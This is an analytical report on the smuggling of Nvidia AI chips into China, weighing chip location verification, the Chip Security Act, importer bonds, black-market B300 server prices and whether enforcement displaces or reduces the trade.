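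The method works only if the chip's key stays secret, nobody has tampered with the landmarks, and the chip is switched on and connected. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald accept that determined smugglers could get round it, but argue that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shenzhen but not one data centre from its neighbour. The method also cannot identify who is using a chip over the internet, so it would not enforce the new limits on renting.

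Chips kept offline are the biggest practical difficulty. A server may fail to respond to a check for innocent reasons, such as being in a crate or waiting for a power connection. The chips in Megaspeed's unopened boxes could not have responded whether they were in Johor or Shenzhen. A rule could require owners to report chips that go offline and let an inspector see any that stay offline. That would also expose declared users who never install their servers, which a check on running chips alone would miss.

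Rajaraman and colleagues propose checking a chip's location over 5G networks, because unpredictable delays on the ordinary internet make distance estimates less precise. Their design puts a 5G radio in the same package as the AI chip and has a licensed carrier run a private mobile cell at each approved site. The carrier would confirm from its records which cell the chip is connected to. A chip that passes the test would be allowed to keep computing for a short period and would stop when that permission expired.

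So far the only test of the timing has been a computer simulation of one device on an otherwise idle cell. Honest replies varied by about 39 milliseconds on ordinary 5G, equivalent to 3,900 kilometres of fibre, and by 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres, on a low-latency service. The simulation left out the check against the carrier's records and some of the features meant to shorten the delay further, and nobody has built the chip.

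Reliability matters more in this design because a failed check can stop a machine. Rajaraman and colleagues set the time limit so that about one honest reply in a thousand fails, and flag a chip only after nine failures in its last thousand tests. A long network outage could still halt a law-abiding data centre. Foreign governments might also refuse to rely on computers that stop working without permission from an American regulator. The design needs new chips, so it would not affect the H100s and B200s already abroad.

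### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own software is much less intrusive and already in use. In December 2025 Nvidia described an optional program that data-centre operators install to monitor the temperature, power use and faults of their chips. The program can read data from a chip but not change its settings, and Nvidia said its chips have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia told Wccftech that the software can also indicate the country where a chip is running.

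In May 2026 Nvidia released the service to all data-centre customers as Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's description of the release, a key built into each chip signs a report on the chip's condition, which Nvidia's servers compare with the expected values every day or on request. This verifies that the chip is genuine and that its software has not been tampered with. Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing a way to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with its servers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The identity check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so the H100s and H200s in most of the American prosecutions are too old for it.

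On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000. The customers who volunteered to use it were also probably not the ones with something to hide, so their clean records are weak evidence about smuggling.

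The requirement is more promising than the voluntary scheme, but Nvidia has given no start date and no list of chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has also disclosed no penalty for refusing. Rajaraman and colleagues object that the software runs under the operator's control, so it provides evidence only while the operator cooperates. TechSpot points out that Nvidia could not switch off a chip even if it detected one in a forbidden country.

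That restraint probably makes the software acceptable to foreign customers, but it also means a smuggler risks only losing his next order and being prosecuted. A front company that planned only one order has little to fear from the software, and Nvidia's requirement may never apply to it because it isn't a neocloud.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Under that version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, as far as is practicable,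 of whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern.

Commerce would choose the mechanism. Periodic audits and location checks based on reply times would both qualify, so the Act would not necessarily require every chip to report its position. If a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, for example because the chip had stopped responding, the failure would have to be reported to BIS after a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but would not have to.

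Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced and that the deadlines have grown from 180 days in the 2025 version to one year. The quoted text supports both criticisms. Announced audits would have the same weakness as the Supermicro visits. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first requirement might not apply until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Read literally, the requirement also covers a chip only when someone exports or transfers it, so servers already abroad would not be covered until their next sale.

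Supporters of chip tracking argue that sellers' paperwork has failed and that the tracking technology is ready. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the United States tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account.

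Both sides may be partly right. Nvidia's software is good evidence that new chips can be tracked in data centres whose owners cooperate. But nobody has published a test on a large fleet whose owners want to hide something, and the Act is meant to catch those owners.

The Act has advanced as part of the annual defence bill. By November the Senate's version included it, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported then that the Trump administration had endorsed none of them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants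 the military spending.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed to enter the final bill, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They said the text had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the package before it could become law, as Congress has done with the annual defence bill for half a century.

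### Approved importers and surety bonds

Governments could also reduce the number of buyers they have to watch. Under an authorised-importer scheme, only approved companies could bring AI servers into a country, and everyone else would buy or rent from them. BIS already has a similar programme for data centres, whose approved members must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. If Malaysia had 20 authorised importers instead of several hundred possible buyers, a few officers could visit each one several times a year.

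Such a list would shut out newly formed front companies, freight forwarders posing as customers and most small trading companies, which would block the Malaysian and Thai stages of many alleged schemes. It would do less to stop large buyers. Megaspeed called itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner, and Company-1 was among Supermicro's most profitable customers, so both might well have been on a list drawn up in 2024. A list of foreign importers would not have stopped Alan Hao Hsu either, because he bought his chips inside the United States.

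The cost would fall mainly on small foreign buyers. An application that required $50,000 of legal work would add 17% to the price of one $300,000 server but almost nothing to the price of an order for 1,000. Buyers who couldn't get approval would depend on a few importers, which could charge more or favour their own data centres. The November 2026 licence rule already has some of this effect. Richard Rudometkin, whose Illinois company sells AI servers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He has a financial interest in the rule, but he also said he would gladly adopt Nvidia's software if it helped his customers get approval.

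A surety bond would back a buyer's promise with money. The buyer pays a yearly fee to a surety, usually an insurer, which guarantees the government a fixed sum if the buyer breaks the rules. The surety then tries to recover that sum from the buyer. American customs requires similar bonds from commercial importers. Bonds for AI chips are still a proposal, and the ten checks that Avellar and Grunewald rate include neither bonds nor authorised importers.

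If chip buyers had to post a bond, the insurer that issued it would have to pay the fine even when a front company had no money left. The insurer would therefore have its own reason to investigate buyers and keep monitoring them. Many front companies would probably find no insurer willing to cover them.

The less often the government can prove diversion, the larger the bond must be. In the earlier illustration, a middleman who sells a server for $1 million with a 2% chance of loss expects to make about $380,000. If the government proves one diversion in four, the bond would have to exceed $1.5 million per server to remove that profit. If better checks raised the share to nine in ten, about $420,000 would be enough. Epoch AI's detection rate of 25% includes cases known only from the press, so the government could probably collect the bond in fewer than a quarter of cases, and the bond would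 have to be larger still.

An established cloud company might pay 1% or 2% of the bond each year, or up to $8,400 per server on a $420,000 bond. A university in Kuala Lumpur buying its first two servers might have to deposit the full $840,000, which is more than the servers cost. A smuggler whose Chinese customer pays in advance could raise that deposit more easily than the university.

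## What black-market prices in China show

Prices are the only part of the smuggling trade that outsiders can follow almost from month to month. A server with eight B300 chips, Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell model, cost about 4 million yuan in China at the end of 2025 and about 22 million at the end of November 2026. Most of that rise seems to have come from buyers bidding against each other for a limited number of servers, rather than from middlemen charging for a greater chance of arrest or seizure. The rise therefore doesn't show by itself how well enforcement worked.

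### From a small markup to a large one

Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than lawful ones in 2024. That summer, Chinese dealers asked about $300,000 for an eight-chip server, about 7% more than Greg Lui allegedly paid in the Los Angeles area. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times finding that Chinese data centres rented out a server with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States.

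Middlemen charged more in 2025. Beven's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, a reprinted Economist article, cites an industry executive who put the markup on banned Nvidia chips at 30% to 50% in the spring. In July the trade paper DIGITIMES reported a price of 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) for eight B200s, 50% above the standard price. Markups on individual sales could differ greatly from the average. Two deals on Epoch AI's list had markups of 28% and 106%.

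The longest run of prices for one product is for the B300, which went on sale in September 2025. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters on 30 April 2026 that the price of a B300 server in China had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million, while the American price had risen from around $500,000 to $550,000. The markup over the American price was about 14% in late 2025, at roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, and about 86% in April 2026, at 6.83.

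After the Spring Festival in mid-February, sellers in China were quoting a little over 4 million yuan for an Nvidia B300 server, according to Leiphone's *B300半年涨三倍*. The Financial Times found the price above 8 million in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, and Leiphone reported quotes of more than 12 million for immediate delivery by early August. The business magazine Caijing's *倒卖B300* gives Shenzhen quotes of over 15 million in September and over 17 million on 10 October. The Financial Times put the October price at $2.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Three resellers gave the South China Morning Post a price of 22 million yuan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

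| Date | B300 server in China | Outside China | Markup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4m yuan | $500,000 | 14% | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 5.5m to 7m yuan | $550,000 | 46% to 86% | Caijing; Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Over 8m yuan | Nearly $400,000 | Over 190% | Tom's Hardware |
| Early August 2026 | Over 12m yuan | $550,000 | Over 220% | Leiphone; American price from Caijing |
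| September 2026 | Over 15m yuan | $550,000 | Over 300% | Caijing |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17m yuan | $550,000 | Over 360% | Caijing |
| October 2026 | $2.8m | About $600,000 | About 370% | Tom's Hardware |
| Late November 2026 | About 22m yuan | $770,000 to $1.2m | About 170% to 330% | Freedom Bunker |

The markups are calculated at 6.8 yuan to the dollar for June and 6.7 from August, the rate implied by Caijing's conversions. At the August rate, 22 million yuan is nearly $3.3 million, not the $3 million given in press reports.

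### How far to trust the figures

The markup depends heavily on the foreign price used. The Financial Times compared June's 8 million yuan with an American retail price of nearly $400,000, which gives a markup of more than 190%. Against the $550,000 that Reuters had reported two months earlier, the markup would be about 114%. Servers with the same chips can differ in memory, networking and warranty, which may explain some of the gap. The markup also appears to fall in November, when the Chinese price was still rising, because the South China Morning Post took its American prices from more expensive listings.

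All the Chinese prices come from a small number of people, most of them unnamed. Reuters had four sources, the South China Morning Post three and The Economist one. Dealers have an interest in making stock sound scarce, and most of their figures are asking prices. Leiphone's sources knew of three or four deals in which the advertised stock didn't exist. The sellers asked for proof of funds and company documents, apparently to learn how much computing power important Chinese firms were buying. In late November the New York Post found AI servers listed for $3 million to $3.4 million on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The Post could not verify the listings, and people in the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

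The best-documented price is in a purchase contract that an employee of a chip-services company showed Caijing on 8 September. It sets 10.3 million yuan per server, including tax, for delivery in four to eight weeks. The employee had quoted $1.35 million, or 9.06 million yuan, in early August, and Caijing interprets the difference as a rise of about a million yuan in a month. But ordinary goods imported from Hong Kong carry 13% value-added tax. If the August quote excluded that tax, the full price was already about 10.2 million yuan and barely rose.

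Tax also makes the starting price uncertain. If the 4 million yuan quoted in late 2025 included tax, the seller kept about $506,000, which would not have covered the American price plus transport. Either the quote excluded tax, the importers never paid it, or the smugglers were buying for less than $500,000. In any case, the markup at the end of 2025 was small, and the rise in 2026 is too large for such errors to explain.

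### The loss rates these markups would imply

The break-even formula can be run backwards. If the whole gap between the Chinese price P and the cost of buying and handling a server (C + T) were payment for risk, the chance of loss would be

p = (P − C − T) / (P + F).

The table keeps the earlier illustrative figures of $30,000 for handling and a $1 million penalty. It uses the $550,000 price for both April and June so that the change in the American figure doesn't distort the comparison. The last column instead assumes a 10% chance of loss and shows the penalty per server that would justify the price.

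| Date | Price in China | Implied chance of loss | Implied chance of loss without a penalty | Penalty needed at a 10% chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $571,000 | 3% | 7% | None |
| April 2026 | $1.02m | 22% | 43% | $3.4m |
| June 2026 | $1.18m | 27% | 51% | $4.8m |
| 10 October 2026 | $2.54m | 55% | 77% | $17m |
| Late November 2026 | $3.28m | 48% to 58% | 63% to 76% | $17m to $22m |

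The 3% failure rate for late 2025 is believable, but the later numbers are not. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 works out at about 96 smuggled servers a day. If as many had arrived in April 2026 with 22% of shipments failing, middlemen would have been losing about 27 servers a day, or 800 a month. The losses that became public in 2026 were much smaller, such as the 30 servers in Kuala Lumpur and the 56 in the Keelung case that never left Taiwan. Authorities don't announce every seizure, and fewer servers may have been moving, but losses of hundreds a month would probably have shown up more in court records and traders' complaints.

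A penalty of $3.4 million per server is more plausible. A small dealer with one server to sell might well want that much to run a 10% risk of prison, so fear alone could explain April's price if small dealers rather than large operators were setting it. By October the penalty would have to be $17 million per server, and hardly anyone could be setting prices on that basis.

In the earlier illustration, a 10% chance of loss adds $176,000 to the price of a server, which would be about 40% of April's gap between price and cost. A 5% chance would account for 19%. By 10 October the gap had grown to nearly $2 million, and even a 10% chance would account for only 9% of it. These shares depend on assumed numbers, but the risk premium would have to be several times larger than the model's estimate to make up most of the autumn price.

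Some of the rise comes from a shortage of memory chips, which has made servers more expensive to build everywhere. The American price rose by $50,000 between late 2025 and April, about a ninth of the dollar increase in China. If the South China Morning Post's figures of $770,000 to $1.2 million are comparable, higher prices abroad explain between a tenth and a quarter of the rise to November.

### Prices before and after the arrests

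The case that enforcement raised prices rests mostly on timing. Pan and colleagues' four sources said that prices had been climbing since early 2026 but rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure, and that the scarcity followed the prosecution of the Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw in March. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) attributes the surge to his arrest on 19 March, though its evidence is the same Reuters story. Leiphone's figures fit this order of events. Sellers were still quoting between 4 million and 5 million yuan after the Spring Festival, so at least two-thirds of the rise to 7 million came in the last ten weeks or so before the end of April.

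Traders who spoke to the Financial Times put the start earlier, saying that supplies had dwindled after Washington stepped up its investigations at the end of 2025, and that Taiwan and Malaysia had then tightened their checks. One trader called dealing in these chips "increasingly risky for intermediaries", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. These accounts would explain a slow price rise before March. They are also direct testimony that middlemen felt the risk, though they don't show how much middlemen charged for it.

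But demand was also rising in those weeks. The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba for its Qwen models, reported up to six or seven times as much use in February and March as in December. Morgan Stanley put the Chinese share of worldwide use of AI models at 32% in March, up from 5% a year earlier. Reuters calls this nearly a tripling, so one of its figures must be wrong. A surge in orders and a wave of arrests in the same quarter would have the same effect on prices.

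The biggest price increases after April don't line up with American prosecutions. The price rose only from about 7 million to 8 million yuan between the end of April and June, when the shock of the Supermicro case should have been strongest. It then climbed to 12 million by early August and 15 million in September, although American prosecutors announced no new AI-chip smuggling case between March and October. The Taiwanese detentions in May and charges in August may have contributed, as may undisclosed refusals by suppliers.

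Leiphone reports that a large technology company in eastern China was said to be buying B300 servers that summer, possibly more than 10,000 of them, and that it told some suppliers to put its orders first and limit sales to a rival. Ten thousand servers contain 80,000 chips, more than a quarter of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in all of 2025. The report doesn't establish that the company got the servers, but even an attempt to buy that many could affect the price more than an arrest would, because dealers were already short of stock.

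### Chips that carry no border risk

Servers that were already in China also became more expensive. According to the Financial Times, the price of a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June. (Tom's Hardware converts the higher figure to both $82,000 and $67,000, so the yuan amounts are the safer guide.) The risk of seizure at the border can't directly explain this increase, because these servers no longer have to pass through customs.

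Enforcement may still have had an indirect effect, since buyers who could not get a B300 bid for older machines instead. The A100 is also imperfect evidence, because smugglers were bringing in A100s as late as January 2025 and some may still be arriving. But the old servers tripled in price while the new ones doubled. If payment for risk had been the main cause, smuggled machines should have risen in price faster than those already in China.

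Prices of workstation cards also rose. The RTX 6000 Pro, a restricted Blackwell card that start-ups use to develop models, went from roughly 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000 in June. The related RTX Pro 6000D complies with the export rules, so it does not have to be smuggled. Its price in China has reportedly doubled too, although Nvidia has discontinued the card, which would make it scarcer.

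For the H200, by comparison, the obstacle is mostly Chinese. Reuters' sources said in April that uncertainty over H200 exports had added to demand for B300s, and both governments were still holding back sales in November, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). By then, an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, while approved chips waited in Hong Kong. Chinese customs contributed to that price far more than American enforcement agents did, by keeping out a chip that would have satisfied some of the buyers competing for B300s.

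Domestic chips did not fill the gap. The Financial Times expected a supply of up to 3.5 million Chinese AI chips in 2026 and demand far above 5 million. Those chips vary widely in power, so the shortfall can't be expressed as a number of B300s, but it is several times larger than any estimate of how many Nvidia chips are smuggled in a year.

### What rents add

Rents are useful because the owner of a server running in a Chinese data centre can charge whatever tenants will pay, however the server got there. Pan and colleagues reported in April that rents for a B300 server had reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. That is about $27,800 a month, or $4.76 per chip per hour. An owner who had paid 7 million yuan for the server would need 37 months of that rent to get the money back, before paying for electricity.

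By June a Financial Times survey found that renting AI chips cost at least as much in China as in America. In 2024 an A100 server had been 40% cheaper to rent in China, which the paper attributed to abundant smuggled supply. The reversal is good evidence that chips are scarce in China, but it is also partly a result of enforcement on the demand side. Many Chinese technology companies prefer to rent Nvidia hardware because owning it might expose them to American sanctions. Their demand raises rents without making smuggling riskier.

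November's prices were also oddly high compared with rents. In the United States, renting one B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to the tracker Liquid Compute. At that rate, renting eight for six years would cost about $3 million, which is what a Chinese buyer was paying for one eight-chip server. The chips may not stay useful that long. Buyers at that price either could not rent what they needed or expected to resell the server for more. A Shenzhen reseller said that B300s had "long been out of stock" for both purchase and rent.

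### Who collects the money

Caijing's account of the Shenzhen trade suggests that many of the people taking the risks are not well paid, which is a reason to doubt that the markup is mainly payment for risk. Restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had started brokering B300s, often without understanding the business. A speculator named Zhou Zijie waited outside a hotel where a seller was supposed to be staying, and the 40 or 50 other people waiting there all turned out to be middlemen. He asked his backer for a fee of about 33,500 yuan per server, roughly 0.2% of the September price, and had not completed a sale in two months.

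Another middleman, Zhang Yilin, said he had transported two B300 servers from Japan in March and April. He planned to keep about 10,000 yuan, because a friend had told him the machines were worth 60,000 or 70,000 yuan each. Their combined price in Shenzhen was more than 10 million yuan. He had no idea what he was carrying, so he did not charge for the risk. Competition among brokers seems to have driven their fees close to zero, and the premium went to whoever owned a server.

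An anonymous trader told the New York Post that people in the business had been earning about $15 million a month. Nobody has verified the figure, but it is possible. At late November's prices, a trader who bought a server for $770,000 and delivered it himself would make almost $2.5 million, so six servers a month would earn him about $15 million. Profits that large are hard to reconcile with a price that only just covers expected losses.

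Discounts for later delivery are another sign of the risk buyers see. In early August a server due in 8 to 12 weeks cost 9.06 million yuan, about a quarter less than the 12 million for one available at once. In September the gap was nearly a third. If buyers paid in full in advance, lost everything when a delivery failed and expected prices to hold steady, these discounts would imply that they put the chance of getting nothing at 25% to 31%.

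But besides seizure in a third country, buyers feared that sellers would break their contracts, as some did when prices rose. Zhou described an owner who had agreed to sell a server for 7 million yuan and found when it arrived that it would fetch more than 13 million. Even after paying a 30% penalty, he would be at least 3.9 million yuan better off selling it to someone else. The first buyer would lose the server, but it would still be in China. Some of the discount therefore reflects the risk of dishonest sellers, and some reflects how much buyers valued having the machine at once. The contract of 8 September required a seller who resold the goods to refund the buyer and pay 30% on top, which was a weak deterrent at September's prices.

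### Shortage in China, surplus elsewhere

The American rule of 16 November on remote access made it possible to compare the markets for Nvidia's B300 chip inside and outside China. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports from CNBC's interviews that sellers outside China began offering thousands of B300s, many of them meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia offered spare capacity to American customers, and rents there dipped. In the United States, the hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19. In China, one reseller said, B300 rents had risen by nearly 10% since the middle of November, and the price of a server stayed near 22 million yuan.

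A worldwide shortage can't produce that pattern. The surplus abroad should have made it cheaper for a smuggler to buy a server, and if there was plenty of competition and the risk was unchanged, the Chinese price should have fallen. It didn't, which suggests that getting servers into China had become harder. Nvidia had reportedly told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and the Financial Times reports that the company's list of approved buyers in Asia had already shrunk by more than half.

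Measures like these can raise the Chinese price without raising any middleman's chance of prison. If a dealer in Kuala Lumpur can't get servers, he has nothing to smuggle, and buyers in China bid up the ones that others still have. Enforcement helps to cause this scarcity premium, so it can explain more of the price than the part that compensates smugglers for risk. The prices make it fairly clear that risk can account for only a small part of them, at least for the autumn of 2026. They can't be used to separate the effect of lost supply from that of rising demand, because the new rule also pushed some Chinese companies that had been renting abroad back towards the domestic market.

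A trader told the New York Post that the stock in China might run out within two or three months, and that bringing in more would then probably be very hard. Traders with servers to sell have a strong incentive to say this. If he is right, the price will depend almost entirely on what the remaining buyers can afford. If smugglers instead get the surplus B300s in Southeast Asia into China, the price should fall, and a fall of several million yuan would be better evidence about the state of the smuggling routes than the rise has been.

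## Whether enforcement reduces smuggling or moves it

Prices in China suggest that servers had become harder to get into the country by late 2026. They don't show whether fewer servers arrived, or how many fewer, because a smuggler who loses one route may find another. Criminologists call this displacement, and how much the arrests and the new licence rules achieved depends largely on how much of it occurred.

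### What counts as displacement

Smuggling can move to a new country, if dealers who shipped through Malaysia start shipping through somewhere else. It can also move to new people, when a new front company takes over the customers of one that agents have closed, or to other products, when dealers who can't get B300s sell older chips. Buyers can also give up on smuggled chips and get computing power another way, usually by renting it. That reduces smuggling, but it does much less to limit Chinese companies' computing power, which is the purpose of the export controls.

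Suppose smugglers bring 3,000 servers a month into China, 1,000 of them through one data-centre company, and agents shut that company down. Six months later the other routes carry 2,600 a month. If they would otherwise have stayed at 2,000, the closure moved 600 servers a month to other routes and stopped 400, a displacement rate of 60%. But if demand was growing and the other routes would have reached 2,600 anyway, the closure displaced nothing and stopped all 1,000. Because the monthly total is the same in both cases, measuring displacement requires knowing that total and having some idea of what would have happened without the closure, and nobody has either for AI chips.

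A new route is weak evidence that enforcement has moved smuggling. C4ADS credits China with a "sustained and adaptive ability" to acquire restricted chips, but its customs records are better evidence that the ability is sustained than that it is adaptive, because the shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia took place over the same three years. To show adaptation, one route would have to shrink as another grew. Two accounts from 2026, the Keelung indictment and the story of the middleman Zhang Yilin, mention shipments through Japan, but those shipments predate the November licence rule and so can't be a response to it.

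Smugglers may also have changed how they pack the goods. The Information reported in December 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had developed a new model on thousands of chips that were dismantled overseas and brought into China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. DeepSeek did not respond at the time, and Nvidia has told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and found such claims "far-fetched". If the report is right, Jensen Huang's point that whole systems are too heavy to hide is less reassuring, because smugglers can take them apart. Even then, the report wouldn't show that enforcement caused the change.

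If smuggling fell, the effect should be visible in China. Recently made servers would become rare compared with older ones, and more buyers would wait for deliveries that never came. If smuggling had only moved, new servers would keep arriving, but their serial numbers would lead back to different first buyers. The Shanghai loan filings that list servers by serial number are the kind of record that could show which happened, but there are too few of them so far.

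### Is enforcement futile?

The argument that enforcement is futile has three premises: Chinese companies will want the chips whatever Washington does, a new front company costs almost nothing to set up, and every arrest raises prices, which rewards the remaining smugglers. If all three hold, closing one channel only moves the trade to other smugglers and routes.

The first premise holds for computing power but less clearly for smuggled chips. A dealer surnamed Wu at Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei market told The Washington Post that prices rise when the American authorities or Nvidia restrict supply, but that beyond a certain point demand becomes very low, which hurts business (The Insider). Demand also depends on what buyers can get legally. Epoch AI reports that demand for grey-market chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, but it doesn't know whether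 demand recovered after Beijing restricted imports of the chip.

Demand has survived very high prices. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that the markup over American prices was five to six times in late November, and that finding the chips in Shenzhen was "simply a matter of asking the right person". Some buyers have certainly dropped out, but nobody knows how many.

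A new front company costs only a few thousand dollars, but one that can buy hundreds of servers is much harder to find. Stanley Yi Zheng's group allegedly had money and Thai companies to name as buyers, and still got no servers, while Company-1 allegedly had the help of a Supermicro co-founder. Few people hold such a position, and smugglers can't recruit them openly.

To replace the roughly 1,700 servers that allegedly left Company-1 in three weeks, smaller smugglers would need about 63 orders the size of Greg Lui's 27-server purchase, and each order would have to get past a supplier's checks.

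Smugglers also have trouble trusting one another, because none of them can go to court when a partner cheats. The Shenzhen traders keep their stock in warehouses there and in Hong Kong and show it only after the customer has prepaid, according to The Insider. A customer may therefore have to trust a stranger with a large part of $3 million. Arrests make trust harder still. Since Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun agreed to give prosecutors information, anyone who dealt with him has had to wonder what he will tell them, and might reasonably avoid his other contacts. But two people who already trust each other can start again under a new company name within days, so an arrest that misses one of them may disrupt the trade very little.

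The third premise is at odds with the conclusion. If new smugglers replaced all the lost supply, the arrests would not raise the price, and nobody would earn a larger reward for staying. Enforcement raises prices only when fewer servers get through or each one costs more to deliver. The higher price then attracts some new supply, which makes up part of the loss. In the simple model of supply and demand used earlier for the risk premium, an added cost equal to 1% of the price reduces the number of servers smuggled by

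(supply elasticity × demand elasticity) / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

per cent. With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, the fall is two-thirds of 1%. It is zero only if buyers will pay any price, or if the number of servers smuggled doesn't respond to profit at all.

A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on arrests raising prices. Demand for AI computing raised them in 2026, and margins became so large that more risk hardly matters. At late November's prices, a middleman in the earlier model could lose about half his servers and still break even. Arrests alone would probably deter few people at those prices, though suppliers could still stop them by refusing to sell.

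### *Whack-a-Chip*, two years on

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, University of California, Berkeley, 2024) made an early and unusually blunt case that controls on hardware are futile. It listed the ways Chinese companies got round the rules as of November 2024: stockpiling chips before a restriction took effect, buying them on illegal markets or through subsidiaries that were not blacklisted, renting them from cloud providers, and writing better software for weaker chips.

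The argument relied mainly on that last method. Tencent, a Chinese games and internet company, had just released Hunyuan-Large, a language model that matched leading open models on several tests. Tencent had trained it on H20s, which were legal to export and, according to Gupta and colleagues, had about three-quarters of the H100's performance. The H20 also had more memory than the usual H100 (96 gigabytes against 80), which helps with large models. Tencent's engineers stored numbers at lower precision, spread the model over many chips, and used a design that divides a model into specialised parts. Gupta and colleagues concluded that further restrictions would not be enough to limit China's progress.

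Gupta and colleagues had weaker evidence of smuggling, and they themselves described physical access to restricted chips as limited. One Tencent image model had used A100s, which the company could have bought lawfully before October 2022. The H100 experiments, by a team apparently connected to Tencent, used eight chips, or one server.

Much of what was predicted has since happened. Washington restricted the H20, smuggling appears to have grown, and Chinese companies kept renting chips abroad. When one kind of chip became unavailable, they bought another.

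The claim that weaker chips would be enough has held up less well. Better software helped American companies too, and it didn't reduce demand for the strongest hardware. *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), an article in the partisan American outlet The Blaze, reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims to have found traces of Blackwell chips in the newest models of DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The companies may have rented the chips, but if he is right, four leading Chinese developers went to some trouble to use restricted hardware. Part of the reason may be that Beijing had blocked the H20, so the weaker chip was also hard to get.

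Erich Grunewald considers smuggling a serious problem but thinks the controls are still effective. Epoch AI's median estimate is compatible with his view. It puts the chips smuggled through 2025 at only about 3% of the world's computing power, roughly as much as the American company xAI had. At that volume, even if smugglers replaced every route that agents closed, China would still have far less than it would buy in an open market. Epoch AI's upper estimate is harder to reconcile with his view, because it would mean that most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 had been smuggled in.

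### Who leaves the trade and who stays

Nobody has tracked which middlemen quit after the arrests, so any answer must be inferred from their incentives and the court cases. The reseller in Texas, within easy reach of American agents, has good reason to stop now that prosecutors have charged people like him. The dealer in Shenzhen and the broker in Kuala Lumpur have much less reason to. Nvidia has described smuggling as a losing proposition, which is probably true for the reseller in Texas but seems unlikely for the dealer in Shenzhen at 2026 prices.

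Smugglers with a contact inside a supplier should also be more likely to stay in the trade. Local salespeople at Nvidia and Supermicro often check customers and inspect their sites, although they have an incentive to sell, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. A smuggler who recruits one gets both the sale and the inspection through the same person. The Business Times reports that Nvidia said at the end of November it would appoint a chief compliance officer, which may make such arrangements riskier.

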